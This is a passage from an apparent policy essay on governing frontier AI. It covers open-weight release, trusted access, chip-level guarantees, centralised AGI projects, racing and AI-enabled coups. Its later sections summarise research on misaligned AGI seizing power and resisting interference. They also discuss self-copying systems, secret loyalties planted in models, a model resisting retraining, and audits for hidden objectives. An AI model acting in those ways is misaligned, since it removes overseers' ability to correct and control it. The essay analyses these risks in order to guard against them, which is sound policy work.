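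Zhipu, the Chinese developer that published GLM-5.3, has since accepted the principle of stricter thresholds for open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by people from Zhipu and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, uses "red lines" for outcomes that a developer must never allow and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for more safeguards. To judge how close a model is to these lines, the framework considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Because nobody can monitor or withdraw an open model, the framework says its developer should act at a lower level of dangerous ability than the developer of a closed one.

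Critics of licensing object to this same difference in treatment, but here a company that publishes its weights endorses it, which makes it harder to dismiss stricter thresholds as an invention of closed companies. However, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 three months before the framework appeared, and the developer still judges its own models. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. A developer who followed the framework could therefore meet every condition on openness without considering whether widely available copies would make an escaped system harder to stop.

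A more basic weakness of verified downloads is that any recipient can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives the weights to 1,000 laboratories and that each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 50 laboratories it falls to about 5%. It's therefore difficult to make a restricted tier both secure and widely shared. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights never leave the host, but they make researchers dependent on the host again.

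Tiers help both sides as long as most models are in the open tier and outsiders can contest the thresholds. In the upper tiers, they mainly transfer the decision about access from the developer to the institute, which may be an improvement if the institute answers to the public. Özcan and colleagues admit that a strict policy could leave most of the world without the strongest models, which they would find easier to justify if many governments had agreed to the policy. The tiers also need rules for moving a model down as defences improve, or models that have become harmless will stay restricted.

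### Trusted access for defenders and researchers

Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. The developer usually keeps the weights, and with them the controls available to whoever hosts the model. Kembery and colleagues describe any such scheme by three choices: who gets access, to which part of the model, and what they may do with it. For example, a hospital's security team might send requests to a version with fewer cybersecurity safeguards, while an auditor might inspect the weights but not copy them.

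The leading example is Anthropic's policy of offering Mythos to vetted customers and the more heavily guarded Fable to everyone else. OpenAI has a similar policy for GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions.

The best evidence for such a programme is that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model. That figure comes from Anthropic, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Still, the earlier example of the hospital and the attacker supports giving defenders a head start, which an open release cannot do. But the programme would have helped Hugging Face in July only if it accepted companies of that kind and the staff had applied before the break-in.

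The main issue is therefore who is eligible for access. Large companies with lawyers and security certificates can prove who they are more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, or a small hospital in a poor country. Nationality can also matter. After the June shutdown, some approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone else.

Özcan and colleagues recommend learning from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive records only to approved researchers who keep them secure. But an AI company's interests differ from those of a research database. The applicants for access may include the company's competitors and critics, and an auditor who expects to need access again next year has reason to soften any criticism of the company.

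Kembery and colleagues propose that companies publish their criteria for granting, extending and withdrawing access, so that people who rely on it know what to expect. They also want governments to consider how to help people who lose access. A fair programme would also have to give written reasons for refusals and allow appeals to someone outside the company, because otherwise applicants couldn't tell a mistaken refusal from a self-interested one.

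Trusted access does least to address users' dependence on the supplier. The security partners who had Mythos 5 in June had been chosen very carefully, yet they lost access on the same day as everyone else. Vetting protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop the supplier or the government from withdrawing access.

Data filtering could make the arrangement less restrictive. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that gathers dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can then cut out. One training run yields a version that is safer to publish and a complete version for trusted users. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data and connecting the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. Either way, ordinary users would lose little, and the gatekeeper would control one field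 of knowledge instead of the whole model. The approach would work better for biology than for hacking, for the same reason that filtering does.

### Public computing and guarantees in hardware

Having the weights is of limited use to someone who can't run or adapt the model. Public computing means government-funded data centres that researchers, small companies and public services can use cheaply. According to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States has about three quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%. He also cites an estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. But cheap access to someone else's model doesn't let a country train its own, and he thinks dependence will persist however low the price falls.

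He quotes Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which suggests that several countries could jointly build large computing centres for poorer countries to use. This would do most to reduce the concentration of power, because a university or a health service could use an open model without renting computing power from a handful of companies. It would have little effect on misuse, because the operator could monitor users, as a commercial host does, but an attacker would go elsewhere. A public operator can also withdraw access, and Gladstein's dissident would have little reason to trust a data centre her government owns.

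Gomes's more ambitious idea is to leave weights public and build the checks into the chips that run them. The idea builds on FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design that would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor to AI chips. The second processor could enforce rules and issue an attestation, a signed record that others can verify. An attestation could prove, without revealing the data or the model, that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing.

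He would start with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies, to prevent secret copying. Chips would also have to report their compliance regularly or lose some functions. An international agency would oversee the scheme, and development banks or dedicated funds could subsidise the first such chips for public services in poorer countries.

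These rules are better suited to overseeing large training projects than to preventing the misuse of open weights. Gomes stresses that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so a record of large training runs would miss it. Chips can count calculations, but the count doesn't show whether the resulting code will be used to attack a network or defend one. The rule on registered copies is also hard to reconcile with open release, since people could download the most capable weights but would need a registration to run them. The scheme might do more against loss of control, because an AI system that copied itself to other servers would need chips that could run an unregistered copy.

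Much of the technology is unfinished. Some processors already have protected areas that keep data secret even from the machine's owner, but most of these are general-purpose processors. In one study that Gomes cites, AI chips ran the same models about 12 times faster on average. Gomes thinks such protection is practical only for small models for now.

Chips already in data centres are a further difficulty, because they have none of the new features and will work for years. Gomes replies that governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals gradually, and that rules for new chips would cover more of the total every year. This is reassuring about training the next generation of models, which requires large numbers of new chips, but less so about misuse, because an attacker can run an already public model on an old chip for as long as the chip lasts.

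The scheme would also depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, so the checks and any exemption would need their cooperation. If one company owned the checking technology, its competitors and their customers would need its permission. Gomes therefore wants an open standard for how outsiders verify a chip, with patents allowed on the parts inside. That would let other manufacturers join but wouldn't increase the number of manufacturers.

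The most serious objection is about privacy. A chip that reports on its owner and can be shut down remotely would help a government watch researchers, punish a company or silence opponents. Gomes acknowledges this danger and cites a warning that governments tend to find new uses for surveillance technology they already have. He would require several parties to sign before anyone could restrict a chip, much as some nuclear weapons take more than one authorised person to arm. Independent auditors would examine a permanent log of every restriction, civil society groups would have a formal role, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them.

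Those protections are sensible, but they work only if the parties who sign are independent of one another. A country that doubts their independence may refuse to buy the chips. Gomes cites the concern that even allies would hesitate to rely on hardware that a foreign power could switch off, and the June order would give them a recent reason to hesitate.

### The arrangements and the four harms

An arrangement helps with both sides of the conflict if it lowers misuse compared with unrestricted release and lowers power concentration or dependence compared with a closed model. The table shows these comparisons, along with loss of control relative to unrestricted release. Public computing and hardware guarantees have separate rows because they act on different harms.

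| Arrangement | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration | Dependence on a supplier | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and tamper-resistant training | Lower where the missing knowledge is scarce | Largely untested | Lower | Lower | **Improves both sides**, modestly |
| Worst-case testing | Lower if a bad result stops the release | Lower only if the tests cover it | Lower if small developers can afford the tests | Lower for models that pass | **Improves both sides** if outsiders can check the results |
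| Tiered release | Lower until restricted weights leak | Lower if the thresholds cover it | Lower for open tiers, little change above them | Lower for open tiers, little change above them | **Improves both sides** in the open tiers, **moves the gatekeeper** above them |
| Trusted access | Lower, and defenders get a head start | Lower, since the host can shut the model down | Little change | Little change | Helps defenders, but **only moves the gatekeeper** |
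| Public computing | Little change | Little change | Lower | Lower, but users depend on the public operator | Helps access, and **moves the gatekeeper** for computing |
| Hardware guarantees | Slightly lower | Possibly lower for large systems | Lower only if no single party controls the chips | Lower for weights, higher for chips | **Only moves the gatekeeper** unless control is shared |

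## Keeping control of AI without concentrating power

A government that fears losing control of advanced AI can limit development to a few companies it can supervise. It can make those companies guard their models more tightly and require systems that obey their overseers and accept correction. Each of these measures also strengthens the people in charge. Having fewer developers leaves fewer rivals who could expose wrongdoing. Tight security keeps out independent critics as well as thieves, and an obedient system will also carry out bad orders.

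Most writing on this conflict is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of AI that would be at least as good as the most capable people at all intellectual work. Much of the disagreement arises because nobody knows how powerful such systems would be.

### The alignment dilemma

Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung set out the conflict in *Misalignment or misuse?* They call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Their argument has seven steps:

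1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity if it tried to, or if the people directing it did.
2. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so AGI with goals its designers didn't intend would have a reason to seize them and to stop humans from interfering.
3. Misaligned AGI therefore creates a risk of catastrophic takeover.
4. Aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people it is aligned with, including bad ones.
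5. Those people could use it to subjugate everyone else, and probably nobody deserves that much trust.
6. They could not carry out such a plan with a system that didn't reliably follow their instructions.
7. Alignment may therefore lower the risk of a takeover by AI and raise the risk of a takeover by people.

One objection to the second step is that AGI need not seek extreme power, because a moderate amount may serve its goal just as well at less risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that some goals have no natural limit. A system meant to prevent as much disease as possible can always use more laboratories, whereas one meant to cure a single patient has little use for a thousand. They add that a vastly superior system could seize power with very little effort or risk. This point depends on the first step. If AGI were only somewhat more capable than a well-organised group of humans,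 trying to take over would be risky, and the objection would be much stronger.

Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits, each triggered by particular situations, rather than a system that consistently pursues one goal. They answer that AGI would almost certainly be able to plan because planning is so useful, and that training could also reward habits of gathering power. They concede that systems with limited goals, or systems that run on habits, might be less dangerous, and claim only that the risk of takeover is credible.

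Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more critical of the fourth step. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that aligned AGI, by definition, does whatever its operators want. They point out that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it served the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a dictator's long and complicated plan.

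They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match people's present goals, from dynamic alignment, where the system adapts as those goals change. A would-be dictator gains more from dynamic alignment because he can keep giving the system new orders. Static alignment limits him, but it can turn into misalignment when people's goals change.

They conclude that whether alignment makes misuse more likely depends on which methods developers use and who can apply them.

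### Which alignment techniques could help a misuser

In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several influential techniques probably do raise the risk of misuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI works similarly but uses feedback from another language model. Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but someone with other preferences could use them to train a model that serves only him. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

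Representation engineering changes patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. A developer can use it to make a model more honest or less honest. The technique requires access to the model's internals. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights.

Work on corrigibility, which aims to make AI systems accept changes to their goals, may be the clearest example of safety research that carries both a benefit and a risk. Corrigibility lets people correct a system whose developer gave it the wrong goals, but it also lets whoever gains control of the system give it different ones.

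Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when people give it unusual or hostile inputs. Greater robustness would make jailbreaks harder without making it easier to give the model new goals. They also see promise in AI control, a set of methods for limiting the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument relies on a comparison with AI that is too unpredictable for anyone to misuse on a large scale. Cutting alignment research probably wouldn't lead to such AI, because companies need models that follow instructions in order to sell them. The argument is more useful for deciding which research to fund next, but this still depends on judgements about how each technique works, because nobody has measured how much any of them changes the risk of misuse or takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum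 and Dung don't recommend abandoning alignment. A small increase in misuse could be worth accepting for a large reduction in the risk of takeover.

### One project or several

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the US government might take charge of AGI development without formally nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project took most of the necessary computing power, nobody else could train a comparable model. It is unclear whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

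A single Western AGI project appeals to people worried about loss of control because it would have no Western competitor to outrun. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether this advantage justifies concentrating power. The table draws mainly on that note.

| Issue | One Western project | Several Western projects |
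|---|---|---|
| Racing | No Western rival to beat, but China may speed up in response | Rivals may cut corners, or may compete to appear safer |
| Security against theft | Fewer systems to defend and more government help, but a more attractive target | More systems to defend, though the government could help to protect them all |
| Safety spending | More freedom to spend on safety, if the leaders choose to | Pressure to spend on new abilities, unless regulators or customers demand safety |
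| Checks on power | Few outsiders able to audit the project or match its systems | Rivals can expose abuses and have a reason to sell access widely |

The project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead, giving the project more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China could pool its own computing power, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to halt it.

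Whether a single AI project would be more secure than several depends on how well each would be protected. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 27%, even if it attracted heavier attacks. If the government helped all three cut their risk to 2%, the combined risk would fall to about 6%, and a single project would be safer only if its risk were below that. Forethought expects that the government could protect several projects well enough, but admits to having no special expertise in security.

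Forethought is more confident about the effect on power. A single project would remove the competitors best able to notice and expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and it would probably work more closely with the president and his officials than any one of several companies could. To limit its power, Congress could confine the project to training and testing models and let many companies adapt them and sell access. But a government can repeal such rules, whereas companies with competitors have to offer good products to survive, whatever the current policy is.

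Forethought's very tentative best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad". It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone who considered misalignment far more likely could accept most of Forethought's analysis and still prefer one project, if it did reduce racing. Forethought also thinks the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, so an accountable single project could be better than several badly regulated companies.

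Hastings-Woodhouse describes seven features that could make a government project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. The most important check is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model or letting an existing one do more. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Technical teams would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time to alert the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

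These features protect better against loss of control than against abuse of power. A fast warning to the president helps if a model is escaping, but not if the president is misusing it. Whistleblower protection and a board with its own legal powers would help more in that case. The plan also calls for preparations against an internal power grab, but it assigns them to a division of the project focused mainly on foreign rivals. A court or congressional committee outside the project would be harder for the project's leaders to control.

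A joint project between allied governments would let each government object to what the others did. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes itself as closer to work in progress, explores this idea. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. But an alliance doesn't protect the countries it leaves out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first successful project would become a world government in practice if AI progress accelerated enough.

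### The argument for racing

Fear of misuse can also speed up development. If the first country to control AGI could dominate the rest, a government might decide that the safest course is to get there before a hostile rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind this view:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Controlling it first would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the whole world.
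- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
- At least one rival is already racing or probably will.

Supporters of racing add that slowing down would not help safety much, because researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves researchers less time at every stage. If a new generation of models arrives every six months instead of every twelve, researchers have half as long to learn from each one before a more dangerous one replaces it. Many safety researchers also design tests for dangerous abilities, but a bad result helps only if the developer is willing to stop.

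A country that won the race to AGI and aligned its system could still face misuse by its own leaders or a preventive attack from a frightened rival. To compete, its institutions might also hand more and more decisions to machines, until people had little influence over those institutions. Laws and treaties could reduce these risks, but they take time to negotiate, even when the technology moves fast.

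Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple two-country game to show how their argument changes the choice. The table shows how much one country values each outcome. Only the order of the numbers in each column matters.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
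| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Both countries therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. In the right-hand column, a country does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. If the numbers are taken literally, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is above one in three.

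This conclusion depends heavily on the value of 5 for mutual restraint, which represents the gains from cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first gave mutual restraint a value of 3, the same as racing alone, and with that figure a country would never do worse by racing. They leave open how likely cooperation is and acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it. Their case is therefore stronger as a reason to seek an agreement that each side can verify than as advice to a country that has tried and failed to reach one. They take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

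They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rivals a reason to follow. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers moved between countries and many leading models had open weights. China's draft export controls and tighter US limits on Chinese use of American chips have since weakened some of this evidence. Both policies make it easier for each government to believe that the other is racing to AGI, though neither proves that they are.

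Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. The leader might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could catch up by stealing its weights. They report that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop even the best-equipped states. This creates another conflict between safety measures, because better security keeps dangerous models away from criminals but also makes it easier for one developer or country to gain a lead that nobody can challenge.

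### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

A coup normally needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could have its models build a secret loyalty into their successors, including those it later sold to the army. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

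In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that existing AI was too limited to help much with a coup. Models have since become much better at hacking, though a coup would require far more than hacking. Preventing AI-assisted coups could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a plotter might unknowingly rely on a misaligned system that helped at first and later seized power for itself.

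One of Davidson and colleagues' main recommendations is to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or insert secret loyalties. But a system that refuses some of its developer's orders may also be harder to correct, for example because it mistakes ordinary retraining for an attempt to take over. Engineers can still retrain a system that only declines to help, but they could lose control of one that actively resists. Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that works without relying on the AI's judgement, and the same principle would make refusal safer in other systems.

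Someone also has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote them, those people gain hidden power. If it defers completely to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, a plotter might find a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, but they recommend testing both the rules and the models on as many strange cases as possible before anyone depends on them. A ban on illegal acts would also fail against a leader who first changed the law, so some dangerous acts need to be prohibited even if they are legal.

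Dividing authority means that not everything depends on the AI's judgement. Inside a company, different teams could control different stages of development, and using a model without safeguards could require approval from several people. In an army, no single person would command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and large operations would need several officials to agree. Governments could also share control with one another, as Britain and the United States did in 1943 when they agreed not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent. These arrangements also help prevent loss of control, since a reviewer looking for sabotage by a colleague may notice sabotage by an AI system. But they slow decisions, and an army in a crisis or a company in a race will be tempted to avoid the delay.

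Davidson and colleagues also want developers to publish the rules they train their models to follow, except for details that must stay secret. Customers, journalists and legislators could then object if a model's rules put a president or an executive above the law. Publishing the rules doesn't show that the model follows them, so they also recommend that independent auditors examine models for hidden objectives, with access to the training data and the model's internals. Such an audit could find a goal that an executive had planted or one that arose by accident. It would be less reliable if one developer were far ahead of the others, because the auditors might not know the methods it could use to hide a model's loyalty to someone.

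Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list governance measures that could help on both sides, including mandatory risk assessments by outsiders, clearer liability for harm and identity checks on customers. These rules could still concentrate power if, as with worst-case tests of open models, only the largest companies could afford to comply.

The most obvious objection to these safeguards is that a powerful leader could remove them. Davidson and colleagues accept this but think removal would often be slow, difficult and visible. A president can dismiss an official who objects, but may not be able to change the terms of a contract without the company's consent. They also recommend buying military AI from several independent developers, so that secret loyalties in one company's systems could not spread through the whole army. This protection requires more than one developer with good enough systems,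 so a single national project would eliminate it.

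## Measures that take effect on different timescales

A government can order a company to withdraw an AI model in an afternoon, as the United States did in June 2026, but it needs years to train independent auditors or help a rival supplier grow. Two measures that would work well together can conflict if one takes effect long before the other. How serious the conflict is depends on how fast AI models improve and spread, compared with how fast people can repair software, pass laws and build data centres.

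### How long each process takes

New frontier models now appear every few weeks. Release dates collected by Epoch AI show that OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 in five steps, counting a coding model. That took 259 days, or about 52 days per step. Anthropic's Claude Opus models took about 85 days per step over almost the same period. These dates show how often a regulator would have to repeat a test, but not how much the risk changes from one model to the next.

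Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by checking how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out in January 2025 and matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached about 4.3 months earlier, according to *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index of ability. The lag may be longer, because the LessWrong post found that it was almost twice as long on private tests, which developers can't train for, as on public ones.

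AISI's estimate of four to seven months on cyber tasks combines two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and almost seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

All these figures are backward-looking. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that in June GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of GLM-5.2. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models would need to make up those nine points. AISI likewise warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close about four months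 later.

The median time organisations took to fully patch a software flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in the telecoms company Verizon's latest study of security breaches, CyberScoop reports. Patches need testing, and installing many of them means taking a system offline.

Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. Less than a week before that deadline, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Audits under Illinois's AI law start only in 2028.

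Computing capacity can grow quickly for a company that already has a building, electricity and chips. In 2024, xAI said it had built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days inside an old factory. Building a new chip factory takes far longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

Treaties are probably the slowest measures to take effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, even though inspectors could focus on one scarce material, enriched uranium. American and Chinese experts have met for unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. More than five years later, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* was still exploring whether the two countries could work together against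 misuse.

| Process | What the figure covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Average gap between OpenAI releases, August 2025 to April 2026 | 52 days | Epoch AI |
| Open models catching up, general ability | Average lag since January 2026, as of May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models catching up, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
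| Software repair | Median time to repair a flaw fully | 43 days | CyberScoop |
| Passing and applying a law | EU AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | 6 years 8 months | The National Law Review, for the new date |
| Building a data centre | First Colossus cluster, in an existing building | 4 months | xAI |
| Building a chip factory | TSMC in Arizona, from announcement to mass production | About 4½ years | TSMC |
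| Negotiating and enforcing a treaty | Nuclear non-proliferation | Decades | Knight First Amendment Institute |

Several of these are single cases, and xAI's is unusually fast, but the differences are so large that better data would hardly change the order. At its recent pace, OpenAI could release more than 20 models between the date the EU AI Act became law and the date its first high-risk duties apply.

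### How the differences create conflict

Suppose a developer builds a model that can break into the control systems of water utilities, and the government immediately restricts access to vetted users. Open models gain the same ability after 6 months. The utilities finish repairing their systems after 12 months, and the legislature repeals the restriction after 24.

The restriction is useful for only the first six months of its two years, when it protects the utilities. It does little in the next six months, because attackers can download an equivalent model before the repairs are finished. In the second year the utilities are safe, but the restriction still keeps students and small security firms from using the original model.

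The restriction can also delay the defence. If the government takes three months to vet the utilities' own security staff, who can't start the repairs without the model, the repairs finish in month 15 and the utilities are exposed for nine months instead of six. The June order caused this kind of delay for 19 days by taking Fable 5 away from everyone, including defenders.

A government that waits for better evidence to avoid an outdated restriction may act too late. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and achieves little once the disease is everywhere. Similarly, the best time to withhold a dangerous model is before anyone has published an equivalent, when there may be no victims yet to show that it is dangerous.

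The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the evidence dilemma. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) suggests acting on incomplete evidence and reviewing the rules every three or six months. In the invented case, a review at six months could have ended the restriction a year and a half early. Quarterly reviews would still fall behind the technology, since OpenAI has recently released almost two models per quarter. They also need officials with the time and skill to do them.

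### The adaptation buffer

A delay does more good if people use it to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

Toner's argument rests on two opposite trends in cost. Training the best model gets more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. Officials can find out who is at the frontier by watching the few largest computing clusters, but to keep everyone from a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, they have to watch more people every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with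 a large plot of land. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Toner thinks that trying to block access indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective, but she supports short delays. Delaying open release extends the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes widely available. Better forecasting also extends it, by letting people start work as soon as they know an ability is coming. If developers foresee an ability six months before the first model has it, and open models catch up six months after that model, defenders have a year to prepare.

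Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what people could do with the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and how far they have spread. It comes in three forms, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into giving him access to secret files:

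- Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt. The company can hide its employees' names and contact details.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer can't tell which to trust.

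Society can adapt to AI without anyone restricting a model. Adaptation can therefore ease the dispute over open weights, because a release does less harm in a well-prepared society. Bernardi and colleagues don't see it as a replacement for restrictions, and they recommend releasing models in stages to give people more time to adapt.

Adaptation is often slow because people have to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works, and repeat this as the technology changes. Even when experts agree on what to do, the public may not understand the danger, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known.

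### Is the buffer long enough?

A four-month buffer may be long enough to fix a single software flaw. Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In* reports that developers took two weeks on average to write a patch for a serious flaw found by Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders. If organisations then took the usual 43 days to install the patch, the whole process would take about two months, half of the buffer.

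The number of flaws is a much bigger problem. In about a month the project reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired only 75 by the time of the update. The two-week average covers only those 75, so the figure for all 530 will be higher. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

More reports may follow. In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software and wrote that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and repair them (quoted in skybrian, 2026, *Project Glasswing*). At 75 repairs a month, repairing all 6,202 would take almost seven years. Some may prove to be false alarms, and maintainers may get faster. But even at ten times that pace, the work would take about eight months, which is longer than AISI's estimate of the buffer.

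Publishing a repair also creates a danger, because it shows attackers what was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos could turn published repairs into working attacks within hours. By late October this capability was no longer confined to closed models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do the same with repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. A programme that produces repairs faster than hospitals can install them may therefore leave the hospitals more exposed for a time. CyberScoop reports that organisations in Verizon's study had fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier.

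Keeping flaws secret for longer would not solve this. By custom, someone who finds a serious flaw gives the software's maker up to 90 days to repair it before telling the public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security expert Himanshu Anand argues this no longer works, partly because others may already have found the same flaw. A shorter period would press software makers to act sooner but leave slow organisations with more repairs to install at once.

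Some defences limit the harm from flaws that haven't been repaired. For example, a hospital that can run on paper records for a week is in less danger from a flaw it hasn't found. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, and Toner suggests plans for economic recovery after a major attack.

Toner's examples of measures against biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government might buy masks within a few months, but researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades. A buffer of several months helps the slower projects only if they are already well advanced when it begins. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had started for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had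 reported that its models were close to this ability.

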